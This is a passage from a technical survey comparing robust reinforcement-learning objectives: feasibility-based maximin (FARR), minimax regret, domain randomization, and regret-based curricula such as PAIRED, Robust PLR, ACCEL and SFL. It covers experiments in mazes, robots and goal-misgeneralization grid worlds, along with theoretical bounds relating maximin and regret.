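Domain randomization also produced an agent that jumps into the lava, because most squares are lava. If finding a goal on the platform took 5 steps on average, searching would be better than jumping only when more than a third of the goals were there. The regret adversary chose mostly platform goals but also some in the lava. Its agent did better than one that jumps in, but not as well as FARR's on the worst feasible goal.

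The results also depended on the training procedure. When Lanier and colleagues trained all the players at the same time, as PAIRED does, neither FARR nor regret training converged. The agents cycled through nearly deterministic strategies, and their worst-case return over feasible goals never rose above −9. The equilibrium requires an unpredictable goal, which such strategies cannot provide. An experiment that used only simultaneous training could have failed to show the difference between the two objectives.

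Ahuja reports a related problem in the game of Battleship, where the adversary arranges the hidden ships. Alternating best responses worked as intended only when the adversary had trained well enough to pick difficult arrangements. Simply including unusual arrangements in training also helped. With this change, the agent needed 3.1 more shots against one distribution of such arrangements than against uniformly random placement, down from 10.3.

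### Random pushes on three robots

The other experiments used policies with memory in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, with 200 time steps per episode. Before each episode, the adversary chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 0 and 10. These set the shape of a beta distribution from which the simulator drew a horizontal push on the robot's torso at every step, up to 100 in either direction. The pushes cluster around zero when $\alpha=\beta=10$ and average 82 in one direction when $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1$.

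For the final test, Lanier and colleagues divided the range into 121 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They identified the feasible ones by training policies on each combination with seven random seeds and averaging the returns. They then ran every method for 100 episodes on each feasible combination and recorded each method's lowest average return. A higher feasibility threshold leaves fewer and easier combinations.

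| Task | Values of $\lambda$ | Where another objective also did well |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1000, 0, 1000 | Regret at 1000 |
| Hopper | 200, 400, 600 | Regret and domain randomization at 600 |
| Walker2D | 200, 400, 600 | None |

FARR performed well in all nine cases. Regret training performed well in two and domain randomization in one, all at the highest threshold, where the test excluded the hardest conditions. Maximin failed in all nine because its adversary always chose pushes too strong for any policy to make progress. FARR's adversary mixed moderate conditions with barely feasible ones.

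The nine wins over each baseline are not independent. The threshold does not affect training under maximin, regret or domain randomization, so the same baseline policies could be used in all three tests on a robot. FARR trained with the threshold used in each test.

### Regret and the hardest feasible levels

Lanier and colleagues argue that regret is suited to building a curriculum but not, in general, to making an agent robust over a specific set of environments. A regret adversary looks for levels where better behaviour would raise the return most, and these need not be the levels where the return is lowest. They add that when the agent cannot observe $\theta$, an equilibrium of the regret game can leave the agent highly exploitable.

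The objectives can lead to different policies even if every environment is feasible. Suppose an agent in a corridor is looking for a hidden goal that is either one step to the left or four steps to the right. Searching left first takes 1 step if the goal is on the left and 6 if it is on the right. Searching right first takes 9 steps if the goal is on the left and 4 if it is on the right.

| Policy | Average steps, goal on left | Average steps, goal on right | Largest excess over the direct route |
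|---|---|---|---|
| Left first half the time (maximin and FARR) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Left first 80% of the time (minimax regret) | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

Under Lanier and colleagues' criterion, the maximin policy is better because its worst case is 5 steps instead of 5.6. A defender of regret would reply that this policy nearly doubles the time to reach the near goal to save 0.6 steps on the far one. The two rules conflict because the agent must use one policy for environments it cannot tell apart. If it could see the goal, it would walk straight there under either rule.

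Scoring the methods by their worst return over feasible environments also favours FARR, since FARR maximises that return. The experiments of Rigter and colleagues had the same kind of bias, but in favour of regret. The FARR results show that it can approximate its own objective with neural networks and that the other objectives often do not produce the same policy, but they don't show that a designer should prefer FARR's objective.

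Worst-case training over feasible environments has a further drawback. No policy can guarantee more than the best achievable value in the hardest feasible environment, and that value is close to the feasibility threshold $\lambda$ if conditions change smoothly from easy to impossible. On Hopper with $\lambda=200$, a policy that earned little more than 200 in every condition could therefore score as well as one that earned far more when the pushes were mild. Minimax regret would penalise the weaker policy for its losses in mild conditions, but it can also stop rewarding improvement, as in the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

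The evidence for regret is stronger when the comparison is with average-return training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) studies agents that learn a substitute for the intended goal, which can happen when the two goals coincide in most training levels. If the goals differ in only 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the substitute loses very little return on average, but its regret in those levels is large. The paper proves that approximately maximising average return allows this failure, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret does not. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than domain randomization. These results do not favour regret over FARR, however, because FARR's adversary would also seek out levels where the agent earns nothing but could earn more than $\lambda$.

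A fairer comparison would also have separated the choice of objective from the choice of environments. FARR uses $\lambda$ to exclude infeasible environments, but the versions of regret and domain randomization in the experiments did not. In the cabinet game, minimax regret over only the left and middle cabinets would also lead the robot to try every time, with zero regret. In Lava World, domain randomization over only the platform goals would give the agent no reason to jump into the lava. Some of FARR's advantage therefore probably comes from excluding infeasible environments, but the experiments don't show how much.

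### Choosing the threshold and checking feasibility

The designer must choose $\lambda$, and a small change in it can reverse the policy. In the machine example, playing safe is worth 10 whatever the risk of stopping, so every value of $p$ is feasible when $\lambda$ is 10 or below. FARR then plays safe, as maximin does. With $\lambda=11$, only values of $p$ up to $1/11$ are feasible, and FARR always takes the risk. If $p$ is really 0.2, that policy is worth 7.14, and FARR's guarantee does not apply.

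Lanier and colleagues say that FARR works best when the task has a natural threshold, for example when completing it guarantees some minimum return. Lava World comes close, since $\lambda=-10$ separates the platform from the lava. The three robot tasks have no natural threshold, so the researchers tried several values. They also argue that tuning one number may be easier than setting limits on many interacting parameters. This seems right for a task like the warehouse, but they concede that adjusting the limits by hand may be enough for a single friction range.

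Feasibility was also unusually easy to check in these tasks. The researchers could work it out directly in Lava World, and the robots had only two free parameters. Random search would be much less effective in a maze with 50 walls to place, because few random layouts resemble the difficult ones an agent needs to practise. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not train the adversary to find new parameters, and leave this to future work.

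Evaluator policies can also make mistakes. If an evaluator fails to learn a level that is difficult but possible, FARR treats the level as infeasible and removes it from the adversary's mixture. The robot experiments would not have revealed this error, because the test also used trained policies to decide which conditions were feasible. A condition that the learning algorithm could not master would have been missing from both training and testing. The opposite error may be worse, because if an evaluator's lucky episodes make an impossible level look feasible, the adversary has a strong incentive to concentrate on it. Training several evaluators for each $\theta$ would reduce these errors but take a lot of computing time, since a single run on one of the robots took about 72 hours.

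*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem for tasks where the agent must stay safe indefinitely. Its method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, simultaneously identifies starting conditions from which some policy can stay safe and trains a policy to handle them. The task defines feasibility, so the designer does not have to choose a return threshold, but the algorithm still has to discover which conditions are feasible.

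## Later regret-based curricula and their transfer to unseen environments

Most regret-based methods after PAIRED generate levels at random or by making small edits to existing ones, instead of training an adversary to build them. They estimate the agent's regret on each level and train the agent on those with the highest estimates. These methods usually transferred better than PAIRED. Their advantage over domain randomization has been less consistent, because it depends on how often random levels are useful and on whether the estimates track regret.

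### Replaying random levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each by how much the agent still seems to have to learn there, and keeps the best in a buffer. The original version trained the agent on new levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, removed the training on new levels. Their method, Robust PLR, chooses at random before each episode between two steps:

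- It generates a random level and runs the current policy there without updating it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the level enters the buffer.
- It draws a level from the buffer, favouring high scores and levels it has not used for a while. It trains the agent on that level and updates the score.

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own record. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), is

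$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(R_{\max}-\hat{V}_t\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has obtained in that level so far, and $\hat{V}_t$ is the return that its value network predicts at step $t$. The other estimate, positive value loss, averages how far the results exceeded the network's predictions and counts any shortfall as zero.

The reason for discarding the experience from new levels is a bound on worst-case regret. Suppose a regret-maximising adversary supplies a fraction $p$ of the training levels and the rest are random. Let all values lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, and let $R^*$ be the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy satisfies

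$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\ \le\ R^* + 2\,(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its proof establishes this one. In a maze, returns lie between 0 and 1. If half the training levels are random, the bound is $R^*+1$, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. With $p=0.9$ the extra term is 0.2, and it is zero only when the agent never trains on random levels.

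An example adapted from the proof shows how random levels can do harm. It has two special levels and many ordinary ones, and the agent must choose its policy without knowing which level it is in.

| Policy | First special level | Second special level | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

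Choosing between the specialists with a fair coin gives a maximum regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But if half of the training levels are random, either specialist averages about 0.25, while either compromise averages 0.26. The agent therefore mixes the compromises, and its regret in each special level is 0.74. When the adversary supplies every level, the specialists average 0.5 and the agent chooses them.

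Robust PLR's guarantee, like PAIRED's, applies only at an equilibrium, and training is not guaranteed to reach one. It also assumes that the adversary knows the true regret and can find the highest-regret level, whereas Robust PLR only estimates regret and selects from randomly generated levels.

### Mazes and racing tracks

Jiang and colleagues first trained ten policies per method for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls. The table shows average returns in mazes outside the training set. The baselines included a maximin adversary that built mazes, but no adversary that applied forces to the agent.

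| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average over eight test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In one respect, the last row is the fairest comparison with PLR and domain randomization, because Robust PLR updates its policy on only half of its steps. At that training length, Robust PLR's lead over both was statistically significant. PAIRED did worse than domain randomization on average, the reverse of its original result.

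One cause may be the number of walls. According to Jiang and colleagues, the original PAIRED experiments gave domain randomization only 25 walls, although PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50. When they gave every method 50, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. After 500 million steps, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze, apart from two types on which the methods performed similarly. Random mazes with more walls contain more of the corridors that the tests require, so selecting levels matters less. Jiang and colleagues used 25 walls for their main results because that setting separated the methods, but random levels are also least useful there.

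The second task was car racing from images. Twelve control points define each training track, and the 20 test tracks copy Formula One circuits, which are too complicated to draw with twelve points. Robust PLR had a mean return of 534, compared with 408 for PLR, 341 for domain randomization and 19 for PAIRED. Adding replay to PAIRED raised its return to 293, still below domain randomization. Robust PLR had the highest mean of these methods on every track, though it led PLR by only one point on the Dutch circuit. This is stronger evidence for regret than the maze results, because domain randomization already worked reasonably well here and Robust PLR still beat it by a wide margin. The racing experiment did not include a maximin or force adversary.

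### Editing levels with high regret

Random generation becomes inefficient as the agent improves, because few random levels are still usefully difficult. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which builds on levels that have already proved useful. After training on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing walls. It then runs the policy in the new version without training and keeps it if the estimated regret is high. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the possible edits as a network in which each link is a single change, whereas domain randomization and PLR draw each level independently.

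ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. This is plausible for most edits, but closing the only gap in a wall makes a maze unsolvable and reduces its regret to zero. ACCEL can discard such a level because it evaluates each edited level before training on it.

ACCEL began its maze training with empty rooms. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained its agents on 15 by 15 mazes and tested them on 51 by 51 mazes. ACCEL solved 53% and Robust PLR 25%, while domain randomization, PAIRED and a maximin adversary all failed. Domain randomization had trained with up to 60 walls, so training with many walls was not enough to solve the larger mazes.

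The other main task was BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. Eight parameters set the size and frequency of these obstacles. Across ten seeds and five test environments, ACCEL scored close to 75% of the maximum, almost three times the score of Robust PLR, the next best method. Domain randomization, PAIRED and the maximin adversary did worse. Much of the terrain was too hard for the robot to learn from, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

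A second experiment used five parameters and longer training. The table shows the proportion of test episodes solved. ALP-GMM is a curriculum method that favours settings where the agent's performance has been changing fastest.

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
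| Standard mixed course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely difficult mixtures | 1% | 2% | 12% |

This table has no maximin, force or domain randomization baseline. ACCEL's results on stairs also show the limits of transfer. An agent trained without stairs handled most rough ground but failed on 88% of staircases.

These gains may not come entirely from regret. Parker-Holder and colleagues separately tested ACCEL's two changes to PLR, editing levels and starting from easy ones. Editing helped in both tasks, but starting from easy terrain mattered more on BipedalWalker, and a designer can usually tell that flat ground is easy without estimating regret. But in the mazes, a version of ACCEL that started from random levels still beat the baselines.

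ACCEL also needed far fewer training steps than POET, an earlier method that evolves terrain along with a separate agent for each course. POET prefers terrain where agents do badly, as a maximin adversary would, but uses hand-set limits to reject courses that are too hard or too easy. Jiang reports that ACCEL reached levels of comparable difficulty in 2.07 billion steps, less than 0.5% of POET's total. However, POET aims to produce specialists, while ACCEL aims to produce a single agent for all terrain.

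### What the regret estimates measured

The results so far assume that levels with high scores are levels with high regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this in JaxNav, a simulated navigation task where a wheeled robot must reach a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They took an agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC scores had a slight correlation with the agent's success rate. They had no correlation with learnability, which for a success rate $q$ is

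$$q(1-q)$$

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was very noisy, so levels the agent had already mastered often scored as highly as useful ones.

The buffers confirmed the problem. The table averages over training, and the last row describes a method that selects levels by learnability.

| Buffer | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
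|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

If ACCEL had succeeded in finding levels with high regret, the agent would have failed in many of them.

Rutherford and colleagues blame inaccurate value networks, which predict poorly when the robot sees little of its surroundings. This can reverse the ranking of two levels. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. In a level that the agent always solves, a network that predicts 0.7 gives a MaxMC score of 0.3, although the regret is 0. In a solvable level where the agent has always failed, $R_{\max}$ is 0, so the score cannot be positive unless the network predicts a negative return, even though the true regret is 1. PAIRED's antagonist similarly failed to reveal regret in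 mazes where neither agent had learned to use a key.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) regularly runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the policy's success rate on a level, and trains on them. SFL needs no value network to score levels, but it requires many extra episodes and applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure. It also ignores any level that the agent has never solved, even one with a regret of 1, so it has no minimax-regret guarantee.

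#### Testing on the worst levels

Hand-designed mazes are a small and arbitrary test of robustness, so Rutherford and colleagues used a measure based on conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance that averages the worst outcomes. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each policy ten times in every level, and selected the $\alpha$% of levels where that policy did worst. They then reran the policy in those levels and reported its average success.

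The second run keeps bad luck from being mistaken for weakness. If a policy had a 50% chance of success on every level, its success rate on the worst 1% of levels would be about 9% in the first run but about 50% in the second. On solvable levels where success is worth 1, the failure rate equals the regret, so this test measures regret on the worst of the sampled levels. It still cannot detect weakness on kinds of levels that random sampling almost never produces.

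SFL was the most robust method on this measure in single-robot JaxNav and in mazes with 60 walls. The established regret methods had little advantage over domain randomization. They did not beat it in JaxNav with several robots, and most methods performed similarly on hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the basic learning algorithm for domain randomization and reused those settings for every method, which may have favored domain randomization somewhat. But they also tuned the settings specific to PLR and ACCEL, using more runs than they used to tune SFL.

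These results are evidence against the regret estimates more than against regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, a version that scored solvable levels by their true failure rate did about as well as SFL. A second version, which used the same score but could also select unsolvable levels, performed poorly because it favoured them. This second version behaves much like a maximin adversary. The experiments included no other maximin baseline and no force adversary.

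### Adding prediction error to the estimate

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the regret estimate by adding the error of a network trained to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. They estimate an episode's regret as its positive value loss plus a constant times the average prediction error. They argue that value loss alone misses regret that comes from mispredicting how the environment behaves.

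TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. After the agent trains on a level, TRACED measures how much the estimated regret falls on the levels the agent replays next, and adds a multiple of this fall to the first level's score. It ranks levels by the total and otherwise follows ACCEL.

On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than domain randomization, Robust PLR, ACCEL and ADD, another recent method for generating levels, did after 20,000. Its mean success rate was 22% higher in relative terms than ACCEL's at 10,000 updates, and training took about 6% longer. TRACED's 10,000 updates took 13.8 hours, about half the 26.6 hours ACCEL needed for 20,000. Domain randomization is still much faster per update, completing 20,000 in 12.4 hours, but TRACED performed better in roughly the same time. Cho and colleagues also report higher success than the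 baselines on BipedalWalker. The baselines listed for these two tasks include no maximin or force adversary.

Cho and colleagues reported results from the earlier point in training because both TRACED and ACCEL began to oscillate in long runs. This is sensible, but it makes the result stronger evidence of faster learning than of a better final policy. Prediction error could also mislead the method in a noisy environment. For example, random gusts of wind would keep the error high even if the agent were already acting as well as possible. The method also estimates only imprecisely how much each level helps with others, because its formula gives the same credit to every level replayed in the same round.

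### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

The strongest theoretical case for using regret rather than domain randomization concerns agents that learn a substitute for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to run to the top-left corner of a maze because the cheese it should find is nearly always there. The paper calls the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere "distinguishing levels".

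Their first theorem concerns average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels, where a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can lose more than $C$, make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of levels in real use. If $\alpha\le\epsilon$, training that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best average return may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. In real use, that policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best achievable average. For example, if every level in real use is distinguishing and $C=0.9$, the shortfall is more than 0.9.

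The second theorem concerns a policy whose maximum regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For every distribution $\Lambda$ over the levels,

$$V(\pi,\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\Lambda)-\epsilon$$

The theorem assumes the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore 0, and the trained policy's regret is at most $\epsilon$ in each level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most $\epsilon$.

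However, the two theorems use $\epsilon$ for different standards. A policy within 0.01 of the best average return can still fail completely in 1% of levels, while a policy within 0.01 of minimax regret cannot lose more than 0.01 in any level. The second standard is much harder to reach in training. The first theorem also shows only that average-return training can produce the wrong goal, not that it will. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the second guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, this amount is half the range of returns.

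#### How rare the levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomization, Robust PLR and ACCEL in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

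With domain randomization, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels, which had the cheese elsewhere. The keys and chests task required a similar share, while 1% was enough in the dish task. All the regret methods learned the right goal in the corner task at 1%, and some did so with fewer distinguishing levels, because these levels were usually much more common in their buffers than among the random levels. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were very rare, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret methods.

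The dish task was designed to encourage the mistake by giving the dish six input channels and the cheese one. When the dish had only one channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust. This design is reasonable for testing whether a method can correct a bias, but the thresholds do not show how common such failures would be elsewhere.

#### Where regret training still failed

Every practical regret method failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Robust PLR can replay such a level only after random generation has produced one. ACCEL can also make slightly altered copies of it, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL learned the right goal even if none of the random levels were distinguishing. A designer would therefore have to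 make the relevant feature editable, but would not need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn.

Poor regret estimates caused the clearest failure. With an estimator similar to MaxMC, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimator underestimated the best possible return in those levels. ACCEL's edits probably spread the error by filling the buffer with other levels. With the best return calculated exactly instead, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. That calculation searches thousands of possible orders for collecting keys and chests, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most tasks.

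Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran maximin versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL on the corner and key tasks, without a force adversary. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. In the corner task, usually about 80% of the levels in the maximin buffer were unsolvable, compared with 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner, so the agents rarely received any reward to learn from. FARR was designed to prevent this failure, but the experiments did not include a maximin adversary restricted to solvable levels.

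## How the objectives and guarantees differ

The table compares the approaches by what the adversary can change and what researchers have proved about the resulting policy. For active domain randomization, "adversary" means the learned samplers.

| Approach | Adversary controls | When it acts | Objective | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Convergence proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular robust MDP | Transition probabilities | Once or at every step, with the same result | Maximin | Highest worst-case value | Finite states, known closed set (also convex if only $s$-rectangular) | Yes |
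| Exact minimax-regret search | Which candidate MDP is true | Once | Minimax regret | Smallest largest regret | Finite list of known MDPs, deterministic memoryless policies | Yes, given enough time |
| RARL | Forces on the robot | Every step | Maximin | Highest worst-case value, at an equilibrium | Forces within the cap, no better reply anywhere for either player | No |
| Active domain randomization | Simulator settings | Once per episode | Average return over a changing distribution | None | – | No |
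| PAIRED | Maze layout, or a schedule of torques | Once per episode | Minimax regret | Smallest largest regret, at an equilibrium | Best joint reply by antagonist and adversary | No |
| FARR | Level parameters | Once per episode | Maximin over feasible levels | Highest worst-case value over feasible levels, at an equilibrium | Correct feasibility checks | Not for continuous actions |

A value that a policy guarantees against a stepwise adversary also holds against any fixed sequence of forces within the same limits, because the adversary could have chosen that sequence. Regret guarantees don't carry over so simply. Regret compares two agents in the same environment, but an adversary that reacts to the state applies different forces to them once their paths diverge. One can treat the adversary's whole policy as $\theta$, as Huang and colleagues do, but the best response to a known policy can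 exploit its predictable behavior, which raises the return against which regret is measured.

### When maximin and minimax regret agree

Let $W(\pi)$ be the lowest value of policy $\pi$ over the uncertainty set, and let $R(\pi)$ be its largest regret. Let $V^*(\theta)$ be the best achievable value in level $\theta$, which ranges from $V^*_{\min}$ to $V^*_{\max}$, and let $D = V^*_{\max} - V^*_{\min}$.

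In the level where $\pi$ earns only $W(\pi)$, its regret is at least $V^*_{\min}-W(\pi)$. Its regret is nowhere more than $V^*_{\max}-W(\pi)$, because it earns at least $W(\pi)$ everywhere. Therefore

$$V^*_{\min}\ \le\ W(\pi)+R(\pi)\ \le\ V^*_{\max}$$

If $D=0$, the sum is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest worst-case value also has the smallest maximum regret. If $D$ is positive, the rules still rank two policies in the same order when their worst-case values differ by more than $D$.

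Now let $\pi_M$ be a maximin policy with worst-case value $M$, and $\pi_R$ a minimax-regret policy with largest regret $R^*$. Since $W(\pi_M)\ge W(\pi_R)\ge V^*_{\min}-R^*$,

$$R(\pi_M)\ \le\ V^*_{\max}-W(\pi_M)\ \le\ R^*+D$$

No policy can guarantee more than the best achievable value in the hardest level, so $M\le V^*_{\min}$ and

$$W(\pi_R)\ \ge\ V^*_{\min}-R^*\ \ge\ M-R^*$$

In the machine example, the best achievable value is 20 if the risky action never stops the machine and 10 if the action stops it with probability 0.2, so $D=10$.

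| Policy | Worst-case value | Largest regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always risky | 7.14 | 2.86 | 10 |
| Commit at random, risky with probability 7/9 | 7.78 | 2.22 | 10 |

Among deterministic policies, $R^*$ is 2.86. The maximin policy's regret of 10 is within its limit of 12.86, and the minimax-regret policy's worst-case value is exactly $10-2.86=7.14$. With random commitment, $R^*$ falls to 2.22, and the worst-case value is again exactly $10-R^*$, which is now $7.78$.

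The upper bound on the maximin policy's regret can also be close to the actual regret. In the first payoff table of Dennis and colleagues, where maximin gives up 100 to save 1, the bound is 101 and the actual regret is 100.

Minimax regret and maximin do not conflict if $R^*=0$, meaning that one policy is optimal in every level. Every minimax-regret policy then has the highest worst-case value and the highest average value under any distribution of levels. A maximin policy, however, can still have regret of up to $D$. Choosing minimax regret therefore lowers worst-case value only when the agent cannot find out in time which level it is in.

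A designer could also combine the two objectives. Jiang and colleagues prove that when two adversaries with different goals supply the training levels, an equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium for either goal alone. The approximation gets worse as the other adversary supplies a larger share of the levels. Suppose a regret adversary supplies a fraction $q$ and a maximin adversary supplies the rest. In any level the maximin adversary chooses, the policy's regret is at most $D$ below its largest regret. At an equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is therefore at most $R^*+(1-q)D$, and a similar argument shows that its worst-case value is at least $M-qD$. In the machine example, $q=0.9$ would limit regret to 3.22 but guarantee a value of only 1.

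These results use the true $V^*$, which PAIRED replaces with the antagonist's return. If the antagonist never learns and earns 0 everywhere, the estimated regret is the negative of the protagonist's return. The adversary then has the same incentive as a maximin adversary, unless the algorithm counts negative regrets as 0. It did so in the settings selected for the maze experiments.

### One impossible level

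Suppose the uncertainty set contains a level $\theta_0$ where every policy earns $m$, the lowest return possible in any level. Then $W(\pi)=m$ for every policy, so all policies are equally good under maximin. Every policy's regret in $\theta_0$ is $m-m=0$. Since regret is never negative, adding $\theta_0$ doesn't change any policy's maximum regret, so the same policies remain optimal under minimax regret.

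For example, if the machine might be broken on arrival, always playing safe and always taking the risk both have a worst-case value of 0, but their largest regrets are still 10 and 2.86, respectively.

Unsolvable mazes weaken the equilibrium guarantee of maximin training. An untrained protagonist and an adversary that builds only mazes with no path to the goal are already at a Nash equilibrium, because the protagonist cannot raise its return and the adversary cannot lower it. The protagonist's policy therefore meets the guarantee of achieving the highest possible worst-case return, which is 0. If the adversary maximized true regret instead, it would gain by switching to any solvable maze that the protagonist fails.

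A level that is merely hopeless can do more harm than an impossible one, because it can determine the maximin policy by itself. Suppose we add a level in which the machine always breaks after one step. Playing safe earns 1 there and taking the risk earns 2, so the maximin policy becomes the risky one. Regret in this level is at most 1, and every policy already has a larger maximum regret over the other levels, so the minimax regret policy stays the same. In general, if the returns in a hopeless level differ by at most $s$, adding it does not affect minimax regret if $R^*\ge s$.

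Adding an impossible level also doesn't change how domain randomization ranks policies, because the level contributes the same amount to every policy's average. The agent does waste the episodes it spends there. A level that is hopeless but gives different policies different returns can change the ranking, as the lava did in the experiments on FARR.

### When one failure is catastrophic

A minimax-regret policy can have a much lower worst-case value than a maximin policy, which matters if a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose a delivery drone has two routes, and its operator does not know whether a storm is coming.

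| Route | Calm | Storm | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000 | −800 | −800 | 800 |
| Sheltered | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Maximin selects the sheltered route. If the operator must commit to one route, minimax regret selects the fast one, even if −800 means losing the drone. If the operator may choose at random, the minimax-regret policy takes the fast route 53% of the time, and its expected value in a storm is −424, exactly $R^*$ below the maximin value of 0.

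A larger penalty for losing the drone makes the minimax-regret policy take the fast route less often, but does not rule it out. If the loss counts as −10,000, the policy still takes the fast route about 8% of the time. The maximin policy never takes it, whatever the size of the loss. Taking a dangerous action with small probability makes sense if the expected return captures everything the designer cares about, but it is a poor way to handle a failure that must not happen.

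A designer could instead set a minimum worst-case value and choose the policy whose largest regret is lowest among those that meet it. In the machine example, requiring a value of at least 9 caps the initial probability of committing to the risky action at 0.35 and raises the largest regret from 2.22 to 6.5. Each unit of guaranteed value above 7.78 adds 3.5 units to the largest regret.

### Three kinds of guarantee

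#### Convergence to the optimum

For rectangular robust MDPs, the designer can calculate in advance how long the algorithm will need. Grand-Clément gives the largest number of value-iteration steps before a test confirms that every value is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum:

$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\|v_1-v_0\|_\infty}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1$$

For the machine, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and a starting guess of 0, this is 77 steps, though the values come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after 63. A policy that chooses actions using values this close loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.18 here.

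Grand-Clément shows that if the set is also convex, the order in which the players commit does not matter. Some maximin policy $\pi^*$ and table of transition probabilities $P^*$ are best replies to each other, so $\pi^*$ is also optimal for an ordinary MDP with table $P^*$. For the machine, $P^*$ has $p=0.2$, and playing safe is optimal at that value.

However, knowing $P^*$ may not be enough to find the policy. In the three-state example, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case table has $p=1/2$. Every policy is optimal for that table, but only flipping a fair coin guarantees 2.37 for every $p$.

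Rectangularity also ensures that one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that without it, the best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is. In the two-state example, the agent hedges only because it doesn't know which state it will start in.

Exact minimax-regret search also finds an optimum if it runs to the end, although proving optimality can take far too long on large problems.

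#### Properties of an equilibrium

The guarantees of RARL, PAIRED and FARR hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a global equilibrium in robust training guarantees a minimum level of performance under the disturbances the designer specified. But gradient-based training can stop at a local equilibrium, where neither player benefits from a small change even though a very different attack would still succeed. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this happened to the agents that did well against their own adversary but badly against adversaries from other training runs.

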